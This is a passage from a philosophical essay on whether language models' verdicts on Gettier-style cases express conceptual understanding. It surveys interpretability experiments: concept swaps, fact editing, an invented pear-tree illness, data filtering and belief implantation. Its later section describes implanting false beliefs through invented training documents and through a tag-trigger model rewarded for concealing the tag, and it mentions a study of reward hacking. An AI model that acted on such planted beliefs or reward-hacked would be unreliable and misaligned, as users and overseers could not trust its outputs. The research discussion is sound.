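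In the best-known example, which Beckmann and Queloz describe, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a direction in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. It also became active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. So the direction can affect what the model writes. But activations that far outside their usual range may have effects that never occur in ordinary use, so a smaller change would be better evidence of what the direction normally does.

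Budding's main evidence comes from a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They altered the model's weights so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The change mostly carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts alone, as we would expect if one part of the network causes all the answers about where the tower is. But when another team repeated the work, editing other places worked about as well as editing the place where the original method had located the fact. So successfully overwriting a fact in one place doesn't show that the model stores it there.

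### Swapping France for China

A more recent experiment leaves the weights alone and exchanges one concept for another while the model is working. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal states that a model is in a position to put into words. Let h be the model's activations at some layer and h_final the activations from which it computes the next token. They calculated how much a small change in h alters h_final, now and later in the text, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

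J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

Combined with the step that turns h_final into words, J gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along the direction for "France" makes the model more likely to say "France" at some point. The averaging separates a general tendency to use a word from the circumstances of a single text.

To swap two concepts, the team measured how much of each direction the activations contained and exchanged the two amounts:

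a · France + b · China + rest → b · France + a · China + rest.

They made the same swap in prompts about France's capital, main language and continent. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave the answers for China. This is the pattern Davies asked for, because one internal state affects a whole family of answers, each in the appropriate way.

The team tried sixteen such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, with twelve swaps for each. The answer that fitted the new concept became the model's most likely answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 40 per cent, and in 101 trials when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They failed most often where the original concept's direction had been only weakly active before the swap, so the model may represent those concepts in some other way.

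The France result may have a simpler explanation. The word "France" appears in the prompt, so the swap may do little more than make the model misread it. Another of the team's prompts, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", avoids this problem. The model has to work out that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team swapped "spider" for "ant", the most likely answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed such an unstated step, swaps succeeded 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

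The team made swaps at different depths in the network to check whether the direction for "spider" simply contains some of the direction for "8". Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it arrives at the number.

One of their experiments also shows why decoding isn't enough. The model read passages in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" was readable from its activations whatever it had to do next. They then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations. When asked to name the language, the model now answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The readable state therefore helped cause the two answers but played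 no part in the choice of language for the continuation.

Anthropic invited Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) to discuss the work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of the commentators, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. This is reassuring because the original team studied its own company's models.

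These experiments don't yet explain the model's judgement that Bob doesn't know. The spider swap shows what the model infers after it classifies an animal as a spider, but not what led to that classification. The equivalent swap for Bob would show what the model concludes after deciding that he doesn't know, but a philosopher wants to know how it decided that. Researchers would have to intervene earlier, on whatever represents Bob's belief as true by luck. The method also has directions only for single tokens, and it shows which concepts are active but not how the model combines them. Finding "luck", "car" and "true" active together wouldn't show that the model represents Bob's belief, rather than Jill's purchase, as lucky.

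### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz offer a way to judge how much such findings show. They view understanding as grasping connections, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding based on what a model connects.

A model has conceptual understanding when it connects many appearances of one thing, as Claude 3 Sonnet did with descriptions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects concepts in ways that match the facts, such as by linking the bridge to San Francisco. This includes tracking facts as they change, as the Othello network did with the board. It has principled understanding, the highest kind, when it replaces a store of separate facts with a procedure that generates them.

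Their clearest example of principled understanding is a small network that learned to add numbers on a loop of 113, where 55 + 71 makes 126 and therefore counts as 13. At first it memorised the sums in its training set and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, it began to get nearly all the new sums right. Researchers found that it had come to treat numbers as angles on a circle, and to score each possible answer c roughly by:

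cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), added up over five values of k.

The score is highest when c is the correct answer. The team also disabled parts of the network at different points in training, which let them measure how well it did with this procedure alone and with only its memorised sums.

For Bob's case, conceptual understanding might mean recognising knowledge under many descriptions, and state-of-the-world understanding would include the fact that a Pontiac is an American car. Principled understanding would be a single procedure that gave the right verdicts on Bob, the woman and the farmer. Nobody has reported finding such a procedure for knowledge, and it may not exist, since philosophers still haven't agreed on how to define knowledge.

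The scheme also inherits the old problem of telling conceptual links from factual ones. Beckmann and Queloz count the link between "cat" and "mammal" as conceptual and the link between the bridge and San Francisco as factual, but by their own description, the same layers of the network recall both in the same way. If a researcher found a link between luck and the absence of knowledge inside a model, only a theory of content could settle whether it belonged to the concept of knowledge or was just something the model had learned about knowledge.

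### Several mechanisms at once

Training penalised large weights, which pushed the small network to discard what it had memorised and eventually rely on one procedure. Large language models have room to keep far more, and Beckmann and Queloz describe them as a "motley mix" of parallel mechanisms, some of which embody understanding while others are shortcuts or memorised text.

Anthropic's 2025 tracing of addition gives a simple case. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the total is about 92, another computes that it ends in 95, and a third computes that it ends in 5. Together they produce the answer, 95, and no part of the network carries out the whole sum.

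Those mechanisms help one another, but others compete. People and models can both recognise that a conclusion follows from its premises, whatever the premises are about. Researchers found a mechanism in language models that handles such inferences correctly, but a model can still give the wrong answer because mechanisms that respond to subject matter can outweigh it. The models were less likely to accept a valid argument about apples, vegetations and institutions than one of the same kind about apples and fruit.

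Memory and more general abilities seem to be partly separable. In 2025 Merullo and colleagues removed the weights in language models that matter for only a few inputs. The models lost much of their ability to recite text and to answer factual questions without a source, but largely kept their ability to reason logically.

### Can a verdict with mixed causes express understanding?

Ludwig's definition says that an intuition comes solely from competence in the concepts involved. A model's verdict on Bob could easily fail that test. Suppose that its preference for "does not know" is the sum of three influences: its grasp of knowledge (u), its memory of similar stories (m) and a general leaning towards cautious answers (c). It answers "does not know" when:

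u + m + c > 0.

For the original story, let u = 1, m = 2 and c = 0.5. The total is 3.5, so the model gives the standard verdict. If we remove its grasp of knowledge, the total is still 2.5 and the verdict is the same. Now take the version in which the thief steals Jill's bicycle and the Buick stays in the garage, so that Bob does know. The model's grasp of knowledge now favours "knows", so u = −1. But the story still resembles the old one, so m might be 1.2, and c is still 0.5. The total is 0.7 and the model wrongly answers "does not know". (Influences in a real network need not add up so neatly.)

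The model in this example has some understanding of the concept of knowledge, and that understanding contributes to its correct verdict on Bob. But it would be misleading to say that the verdict expresses the understanding, because both answers would be the same without it.

But Williamson's dilemma is already a reason to drop "solely", and people would often fail the test too. Sam may have heard a similar story years ago, or he may be cautious and like to say that others don't know things. His verdict can still express his understanding if he would have reached it without those influences, and would have changed it had Bob's reason been a good one. Similarly, a model's verdict can express understanding if its grasp of the concept would be enough to produce that verdict, and would prevail when memory and habit favour a different one. A model may meet these conditions for some families of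 cases and not for others, so the answer will often be a matter of degree.

Beckmann and Queloz still see a difference between people and models. People also use shortcuts, but they can notice and override them, and they try to bring many facts under a few principles. Models seem to lack this kind of central control, so their success on a wide range of questions doesn't show which mechanisms produced their answers. Beckmann and Queloz may overestimate people, since the participants whose moral verdicts shifted with the order of the cases presumably didn't notice the shift.

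### Can a model tell us how it judged?

Asking a model why it gave its verdict is much easier than tracing its computation but less reliable, because the model can give an explanation that describes how most people reason and not how it did. Someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper adds 6 and 9, writes down 5, carries 1, and then adds the tens. If Claude 3.5 said it used that method, it would be describing something the tracing did not find. Dehaene and Naccache report that Anthropic's researchers compared a model's account of its addition with what it had done and found little relation between them.

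They add that people do this too. In experiments on choice blindness, people defend a choice they did not make. Sam's explanation of his verdict on Bob may be partly invented, but we don't usually take this to show that he doesn't understand the concept of knowledge.

Gurnee and colleagues showed that a model's reports are sometimes connected to its internal states. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. It was about to say "soccer", but after they swapped the direction for "soccer" inside the model with the one for "rugby", it said "rugby". They also split each concept's representation into a small part that lay along these directions for words and a remainder that made up about 93 per cent of it. Swapping the small part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in only 5 per cent.

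A model can report only a small part of what goes on inside it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this with the human brain, where we have access to a plan to go shopping but not to the circuits that control our breathing.

Asking a model a question can also change which states it can report. To continue a text with lines of equal length, a model has to keep count of the characters, but no numbers appeared among its reportable states while it was writing. When it was asked how long a line was, number words appeared and it answered "46". Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65" but did not change where the model broke its lines. The model's original answer was correct, but it came from a different state than the one that had guided the line breaks.

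Similarly, asking a model whether it said "does not know" because Bob was lucky may bring luck into its reportable states for the first time. Its answer, "Yes, because he was lucky", would then describe the case well but be poor evidence of what produced the earlier verdict.

Some judgements may not pass through reportable states. When the team suppressed the ten most active of these directions at every position, across many layers, the model almost completely lost the ability to answer questions like the one about the spider's legs, but its judgements of whether sentences were grammatically acceptable hardly changed. People often can't explain their grammatical intuitions either, so a model's failure to explain a verdict is no reason to deny that the verdict is an intuition.

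If a model reported that it simply seems to it that Bob doesn't know, as a follower of Bealer might hope, the report would be hard to interpret. Suppressing the reportable states made Sonnet 4.5 describe its own processing in flat, mechanical language, but it also made the model describe a person opening a letter from a long-lost friend that way. The model's use of the language of experience apparently depends on the same states whether it is describing itself or someone else.

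### Does a state that does the work have a definite content?

Suppose researchers find a state inside a model that is active in the cases of Bob, the woman and the farmer, and that changing it changes all three verdicts. They label it "true by luck". But the state might equally indicate that the story contains a twist, or that the character would be embarrassed to learn the truth. A sceptic can say that causal evidence shows which state affects the verdicts but doesn't settle what that state is about, if it is about anything.

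Beckmann and Queloz consider a related worry about climate models. Researchers could work out where the jet streams are from the numbers in such a model, but nobody would say that it understands jet streams. They answer that a state represents something only if it plays a causal role in the system's successful behaviour and the system's use of it explains that success. This rules out patterns that only an outside observer uses. However, it doesn't settle whether a state represents luck or a twist if both occur with the same verdicts in every story that the researchers have tried.

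More interventions and better stories can narrow down what the state represents. For example, a story might have a twist but no luck, such as one in which the thief returns the Buick before Jill notices it is gone. If the state is also active in that story, "true by luck" is the wrong label for it. Conceptual-role theorists can add that the state's content depends on everything else it does, such as whether it makes the model advise Bob to check before he bets on Jill's car.

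Another reply, which Beckmann and Queloz take from Mollo and Millière, appeals to the model's history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because they were selected for pumping it, and a heart that fails to pump is defective. Training similarly keeps the internal states that improve a model's predictions, so these states can acquire the function of representing something. If a state with such a function becomes active in the wrong case, that is an error. This gives the sceptic a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on how researchers label the state.

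Training rewards the model for predicting what people write, so a state selected for that purpose might have the function of tracking what people call knowledge, which is not always knowledge. Writers say that everyone in the Middle Ages "knew" the Sun went round the Earth, and a model that predicts text well should give the word a high probability there. Post-training might shift the function towards being right, or towards whatever the people who rank the model's answers approve of.

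We can tell the two candidates apart in this case, at least, because a state that represents what people call knowledge should be active for the sentence about the Sun, while a state that represents knowledge should be inactive. No experiment will have tested every finer distinction, but the same is true of Sam. He learned "know" from people who sometimes misused it, and nobody has checked that his concept picks out knowledge rather than something that coincides with it in every case he has met.

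## What experiment could test whether judgements rest on content?

No experiment can tell us which account of content is true. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, bring out the reason with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP finds its answers in a table of past observations and gets 83 per cent of a test right. EQUATION computes them from a law of physics,

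d = ½gt²,

and gets only 76 per cent right, because the formula ignores air resistance. Two scientists could agree on these facts and still disagree about which program understands falling objects better. One thinks that understanding consists in good performance. The other thinks that it consists in having the right structure inside, and that a test score is only indirect evidence of this. More testing would not settle their dispute.

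An atomist and a theory-theorist could agree about everything a model does with the word "know" and still disagree about whether it has the concept of knowledge. But each account sets conditions for having a concept, and an experiment can show whether a model meets them.

### Predictions about a sick pear tree

The conditions are easiest to compare on a single concept that no model has met before. Suppose that researchers make up an illness of pear trees and call it vesk. A fungus in the roots keeps the tree from taking up a certain salt, and without the salt its leaves turn blue and its fruit turns bitter. Chalk in the soil kills the fungus. (The illness is imaginary, and so are the study and the results described below, which serve only as an illustration.)

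For an atomist, a model has the concept if some internal state has the right link to vesk, whatever the model believes about it. Researchers would look for a state that is active for infected trees and inactive for healthy ones. They would then persuade the model that vesk is harmless, or that it is a curse, and check whether the state still separates the two kinds of tree. This would test only part of the atomist's condition, which requires a link to a property in the world. No tree has vesk, so the state can track only descriptions of infected trees. A fairer test would use a real property that has no name yet, such as an unusual pattern of veins in a leaf, and a model that can process photographs.

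Theory-theory predicts that changing a central causal belief will shift many verdicts. Researchers might tell the model that a beetle, not the fungus, keeps the tree from taking up the salt, and that the fungus only feeds on roots the beetle has already killed. The model should then change its verdicts on trees with beetles but no fungus, and on trees with fungus but no beetles. It should also stop assuming that chalk cures the illness. A model that changes only its answer to "What causes vesk?" has probably just learned a new sentence.

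A conceptual-role theorist must list the inferences that belong to the concept before the test, because choosing them afterwards would let the theory fit any result. Suppose one of them runs from "this tree has vesk" to "this tree is infected now" and back. Replacing "is infected now" with "has been infected at some time" should give the model a different concept that also applies to cured trees. The belief that vesk is most common in wet valleys is peripheral, so reversing it should not affect verdicts on trees whose roots the story describes.

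| Account | Researchers change | If the model meets the condition | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomism | Beliefs about vesk | One state still separates infected trees from healthy ones | The state changes with the beliefs |
| Theory-theory | The cause of the illness | Verdicts change on many kinds of tree | Only statements about the cause change |
| Conceptual role | A constitutive inference or a peripheral belief | Only the change to the inference alters the concept | Both changes have the same effect, or neither has any |

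### Teaching vesk in three ways

The researchers now take three copies of one model and give each a different lesson. The first copy reads a definition that says a pear tree has vesk if and only if the fungus is alive in its roots. The second reads 200 descriptions of trees, each labelled "vesk" or "not vesk". The third reads the small theory about the fungus, the salt and the chalk. Allen traces the definition lesson to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who in 1955 imagined giving a robot a definition and a description of an individual, and asking whether the concept applied.

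Suppose the labelled examples have an easily overlooked fault, which is that every tree with vesk has blue leaves and every tree without it has green ones. The lessons then support different verdicts on some new trees.

| New tree | Taught by definition | Taught by instances | Taught by theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living fungus in the roots, green leaves | Vesk | Not vesk, if the model learned to look at the leaves | Vesk |
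| Healthy roots, leaves that children have dyed blue | Not vesk | Vesk, if the model learned to look at the leaves | Not vesk |
| Blue leaves, chalky soil, no mention of the roots | Cannot tell | Vesk, if the model learned to look at the leaves | Not vesk |

The copies have to answer immediately, without written reasoning. The stories should also describe the infection in words that the lessons didn't use, or a copy could succeed by matching phrases. Chalk is better than copper because gardeners use copper against fungi, and the copy that read only the definition could use that fact to work out the verdict on the last tree.

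### Removing the concept

Suppose the copy that learned the theory does well on new trees. The researchers then look for the state that represents vesk. They use stories that never contain the word "vesk", since otherwise they might find a state that represents the word rather than the concept. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) took this precaution with real concepts. Its examples about democracy, for instance, contain no word that begins with "democra".

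The researchers then remove this state and ask for the verdicts again. As a matched control, they separately remove a state that is equally strong but represents something irrelevant, such as whether the orchard is on a slope. In this invented result, the model's accuracy is 0.88 when it is intact, 0.55 without the state for vesk, and 0.84 without the control state:

loss from removing vesk = 0.88 − 0.55 = 0.33

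loss from removing the control = 0.88 − 0.84 = 0.04

concept-specific loss = 0.33 − 0.04 = 0.29.

Guessing would give 0.50 on yes-or-no questions, so the intact model scores 0.38 above chance. The concept-specific loss is about three quarters of that advantage. If each accuracy comes from 200 separate cases, a 95 per cent interval for the loss runs from about 0.20 to 0.38, so the loss is very unlikely to be due to which trees the researchers happened to pick.

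A large loss could still mean that the model can no longer follow stories about trees. The researchers should therefore ask it about other details, such as who dyed the leaves. They should also teach it a second invented illness and check that the intervention leaves its verdicts on that illness unchanged. They should then reverse the intervention by copying the state from a story about an infected tree into a story about a healthy one, to see whether the model now classifies the healthy tree as having vesk.

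*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers showed a model national flags and asked for each country's capital. To test whether the model needed the part of its state that represented the country or the capital, they replaced that part with the matching part from a run with a plain grey picture. They also moved that part from the flag run into the grey run, to test whether it was enough to produce the answer.

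If accuracy stayed near 0.88 without the state for vesk, or if removing the control lowered accuracy as much as removing that state did, that would count against grounding. So would the model saying that the dyed tree had vesk, since the state would then seem to stand for blue leaves. But a failed removal is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model may represent vesk in several places and the researchers may have found only one.

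### Can a model learn a concept from a lesson?

Researchers have already tried most parts of such an experiment. For instance, *Concept Tokens* (2026) taught a model about the Austral Tower, a fictional tower in Montevideo, from an encyclopedia-style article in which a new token stood for the tower. It then tested the model on unrelated tasks, such as making a joke about the tower. These tasks test whether a model can use what it has read. But "Austral Tower" names a single object, so there are no new cases for the model to classify.

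In other work, models have connected descriptions with instances. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts an experiment in which a model was trained on text describing a fictional chatbot, Pangolin, that speaks German. When researchers later addressed the model as Pangolin, it answered in German. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tested the opposite step. It trained a model on descriptions of how certain classes behave, without examples, and then tested whether the model could recognise a class from examples of its behaviour. It compared this model with a control that had not been trained on the descriptions. The vesk study needs the same comparison, because a model not trained on vesk might guess from the word "fungus" that vesk is an illness.

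Teaching a concept through examples tends to leave its boundaries vague. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) trained models to pick up new words from a few sentences. One of the models then wrote definitions that captured the core of each meaning but were less precise than the true definitions. That level of precision would be enough for ordinary trees, but the test depends on the unusual ones.

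A made-up word is also better than a familiar word with a new meaning. *KoAGE* (2026), a study of recent Korean words, found that once a model had interpreted a familiar word in one way, it often kept that reading even when given the correct definition. Familiar objects seem to cause the same problem. In *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), models that had seen an object with an invented name used the name most often when the object was new, and least often when they already had an ordinary word for it. If vesk closely resembled a real disease of pear trees, a model might likewise fall back on the real one.

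### Is the concept really absent from the training text?

Researchers can easily keep "vesk" out of the training text because they made the word up, but removing an existing concept is much harder. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that models could complete, word for word, some passages that researchers had deleted from the training data. For every such passage they looked up, the researchers found a near-copy that their check for overlapping text had missed.

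A concept can also remain in another part of a system. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), researchers withheld concepts such as the zebra from the training stage that taught a model to connect text with pictures, removing every example whose text named the object or whose picture seemed to show it. The model's language component could still recognise the concept from questions such as "What is a zebra?"

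Even a perfect filter leaves related evidence behind. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models only on games without a check, which is an attack on the king that a player must answer on the next move. They tested the models on pairs of positions in which a king was in check, with the same two candidate moves for both. In one position only the first move was legal, and in the other only the second. A model whose preference did not depend on the board would never get both positions right. The smallest model preferred the legal move in both positions in 65 per cent of pairs, and the largest in 78 per cent, compared with 93 to 97 per cent for models trained on complete games.

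So the models had learned a good deal about check without seeing one. But games without a check still contain a lot of relevant evidence, since no player moves a king onto an attacked square. The same problem arises in studies of grammar. *Under the Influence* (2026) recounts that models trained on text without phrases like "a beautiful five days" could still generalise to them, apparently with the help of related phrases. An experiment that added invented words to the training text to test whether models would learn from indirect evidence got a negative result. It is therefore unclear how much of the models' success comes from real generalisation and how much from leftover evidence.

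Marosi and Antal also used a good matched control. They withheld the correct replies to check from a model's training signal, then restored either those replies or a scrambled version with the same statistical difficulty. New models learned both rules at about the same speed, but models that had already learned the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled rule as for the real one. Their earlier training had therefore prepared them for the real rule in particular.

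Another of their results suggests that teaching by examples can fail to teach the general rule. A model was trained to reply to checks by knights, which no other piece can block. Its probability of a legal move rose from 0.57 to 0.90 in new positions of that kind, but fell from 0.39 to 0.35 in positions where blocking was the only legal reply. A learner who had picked up the rule that the king must get out of attack should have improved at both. The vesk study could copy this test by teaching a model about the illness only with summer examples, then testing it on trees in winter.

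A filtered model may also fail for reasons unrelated to the concept. For example, the filter may have removed most of the multiple-choice questions that would have taught the model how to take the test. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered out text about hazardous biology, checked for this by training its models on the format of the test. The filtered model still did much worse than the unfiltered one, so it probably lacked the knowledge.

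The number zero is the closest thing to a new concept in this work. *Nothing from Something* (2026) trained models based on GPT-2, an early language model, on arithmetic without zero, then gave them problems that required it. These problems were hard for the models, though earlier training on ordinary language helped. That language presumably included words such as "nothing" and "none", so it may have supplied part of the concept.

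### Changing what a model believes

To test theory-theory and conceptual-role accounts, researchers have to change a model's beliefs about vesk. Early attempts to edit concepts had limited success. In *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) gave each of 452 concepts the definition of another. A model that learns that a publisher is a very tall building, for example, should then deny that Victoria University Press is a publisher. With the two most successful methods, a small Llama 2 model reproduced the new definitions with over 90 per cent accuracy, but changed only about a third of its verdicts on instances. After ordinary further training, it reproduced the definitions perfectly but changed less than 1 per cent of its verdicts.

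This looks like the gap between defining and applying a concept that the potemkin tests found, but the edits were strange. A person told that publishers are very tall buildings would probably think the speaker had made a mistake and keep counting Victoria University Press as a publisher. The score also allows changes in opposite directions to cancel. For one model that received the new definitions in its prompt, the score was about −18 per cent, meaning that it accepted more instances after the change than before.

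Later methods change beliefs more thoroughly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if it were true. One was that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F. Unless a fact was blatantly false, the models mostly acted on it in related tasks, which for the cake example included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Facts implanted by editing the weights directly, one sentence at a time, mostly failed to carry over to related tasks.

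That is roughly what theory-theory requires, but the documents may have taught some of the spread directly, because they were based on long descriptions of a world in which the fact was true, including the fact's likely consequences. The training documents for the vesk study would have to mention the beetle without discussing any of the kinds of tree in the test.

A model may also not fully believe what it was trained to believe. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used that law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when they asked it to criticise a text. A probe could separate most of the implanted falsehoods from genuine facts, except for the most plausible ones, and it relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios. So the model may have been supposing some of these falsehoods rather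 than believing them. This matters less here than in a study of belief, because a person can suppose that a beetle causes vesk and work out which trees would then have it, and her verdicts would still show how her theory works.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as compatible with good behaviour. As its full title reports, this did not prevent the wider misbehaviour that can follow when a model learns to reward-hack. Implanted beliefs therefore don't always affect a model's behaviour as widely as researchers hope.

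Training a separate model for every belief is slow. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters trained to accept any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. After training on 10,000 invented facts, the model acted on new ones without mentioning the tag in 86 per cent of its answers to simple questions, compared with 9 per cent before. With such a model, an experimenter could quickly try dozens of central and peripheral beliefs about vesk. However, the models could reason in writing, so these results are weak evidence about immediate verdicts. In a later stage, Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag, and they acknowledge that training a model on one of their own measures makes that measure harder to trust.

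Changing a belief can also damage a model's other abilities. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things such as orrenite, an invented substance, were real or fictional. Models trained on a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell the difference, while the model that used the tag kept most of it. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) found that a model's general abilities declined faster when researchers edited definitions than when they edited ordinary facts. A shift in verdicts on vesk could therefore come from general damage. Researchers should make an equally large change to a peripheral belief, such as where vesk is common, and subtract its effect just as they subtracted the loss from the control state.

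### Who decides which verdicts are correct?

After a change of belief, some verdicts should change and others should stay the same, and researchers have to say in advance which. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives an easy case. If a model learns that the United States has a new president, it should change its answer about who the First Lady is, but not its answer about the capital.

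Other cases only look easy. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) tests whether edits spread according to rules such as this one:

spouse(X, Y) ∧ citizenship(X, Z) ⇒ nationality(Y, Z).

Under this rule, a model that learns of a change in the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship should also change its answer about her husband's nationality. But spouses can have different nationalities, so a model that left his unchanged would lose marks for a sensible judgement.

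The word "vesk" can raise the same problem. The copy that learned the theory never read a definition, so it could reasonably use "vesk" for the infection or for the blue leaves and bitter fruit that the infection causes. An infected tree whose leaves are still green fits the first meaning but not the second. To avoid this problem, researchers could teach people the same lessons and score the models only on cases where nearly all of those people agree. The researchers should choose those cases before they see any model's answers, or they might be tempted to drop the ones that models get wrong.

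A model could match people's verdicts without reaching them in the same way. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes a study in which GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on stories about characters with false beliefs. Its performance dropped when another researcher made small changes to the stories. As with exams, a test that measures an ability in people may not measure it in a model, so the vesk study needs the removal experiment as well as the verdicts.

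### Can an invented concept stand in for knowledge?

Success with vesk would show that a model can acquire a concept and judge by it, but not that the model has the concept of knowledge, which it would have to learn from many ordinary sentences rather than from a lesson.

An invented verb would be a closer match. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) suggests varying the sentences models learn from to study how they learn that "know" requires truth and "think" doesn't. Researchers could teach a model the verb "dorp" from stories in which characters dorp only what is true and only when they have good evidence, with no lucky guesses. They could then ask the model whether Bob dorps that Jill drives an American car.

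However, the model might simply treat "dorp" as a new word for "know". A similar question arises in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025). Further training helped a model learn new rules that shared logical parts with the rules it had practised, but the model stayed near chance on some rules that people can learn. The study suggests that the training mostly brought out concepts the model already had. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) defends a view on which that still counts as a kind of learning, because having a concept is a matter of degree and anything that makes a concept easier to represent increases the degree. But we want to know where the verdict on Bob comes from, and a model that translates "dorp" as "know" may take the verdict from the philosophy in its training data.

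The concept of cause is even harder to replace. The theory of vesk describes what the fungus does to the tree, so a model must already have some grasp of causes to learn it. Some philosophers would also require, as Hume did, that the idea of cause come from something felt in experience, which no lesson in words could provide. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) argues that a conceptual-role theorist who drops this requirement has changed the account of what causal thoughts are about. The theorist could agree and say that the new account is better, and no result about pear trees would decide between the two accounts.

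Experiments on knowledge may be able to avoid stand-ins altogether by using models trained only on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't reliably work. Talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page describes a base model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, more than thirty years before Gettier's paper. A modern model with the same design and amount of training computation is also available. Researchers could give both models new stories like Bob's and compare the probabilities of "knows" and "does not know". If the old model also favoured "does not know", and switched to "knows" when Bob's reason was a good one, it could hardly be repeating the literature on Gettier.

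The experimenters should use the base version, because the makers trained the conversational version partly on another language model's ratings of its answers, and those ratings could have passed on modern verdicts. The experimenters would also have to check whether modern text had slipped into the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) does this for models of the same kind by measuring the probability they assign to text about 2,344 historical events. Text about events after a model's cutoff should get a lower probability than text about earlier ones.

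At least one such case appears in text from before 1931. In *The Problems of Philosophy*, published in 1912, Bertrand Russell describes a man who believes that the late Prime Minister's last name began with a B. The man is right, because the late Prime Minister was Campbell-Bannerman, but he thinks it was Balfour, so Russell says his belief isn't knowledge. The researchers would have to find out whether the training text includes that passage and, if it does, whether a model trained without it gives the same verdicts.
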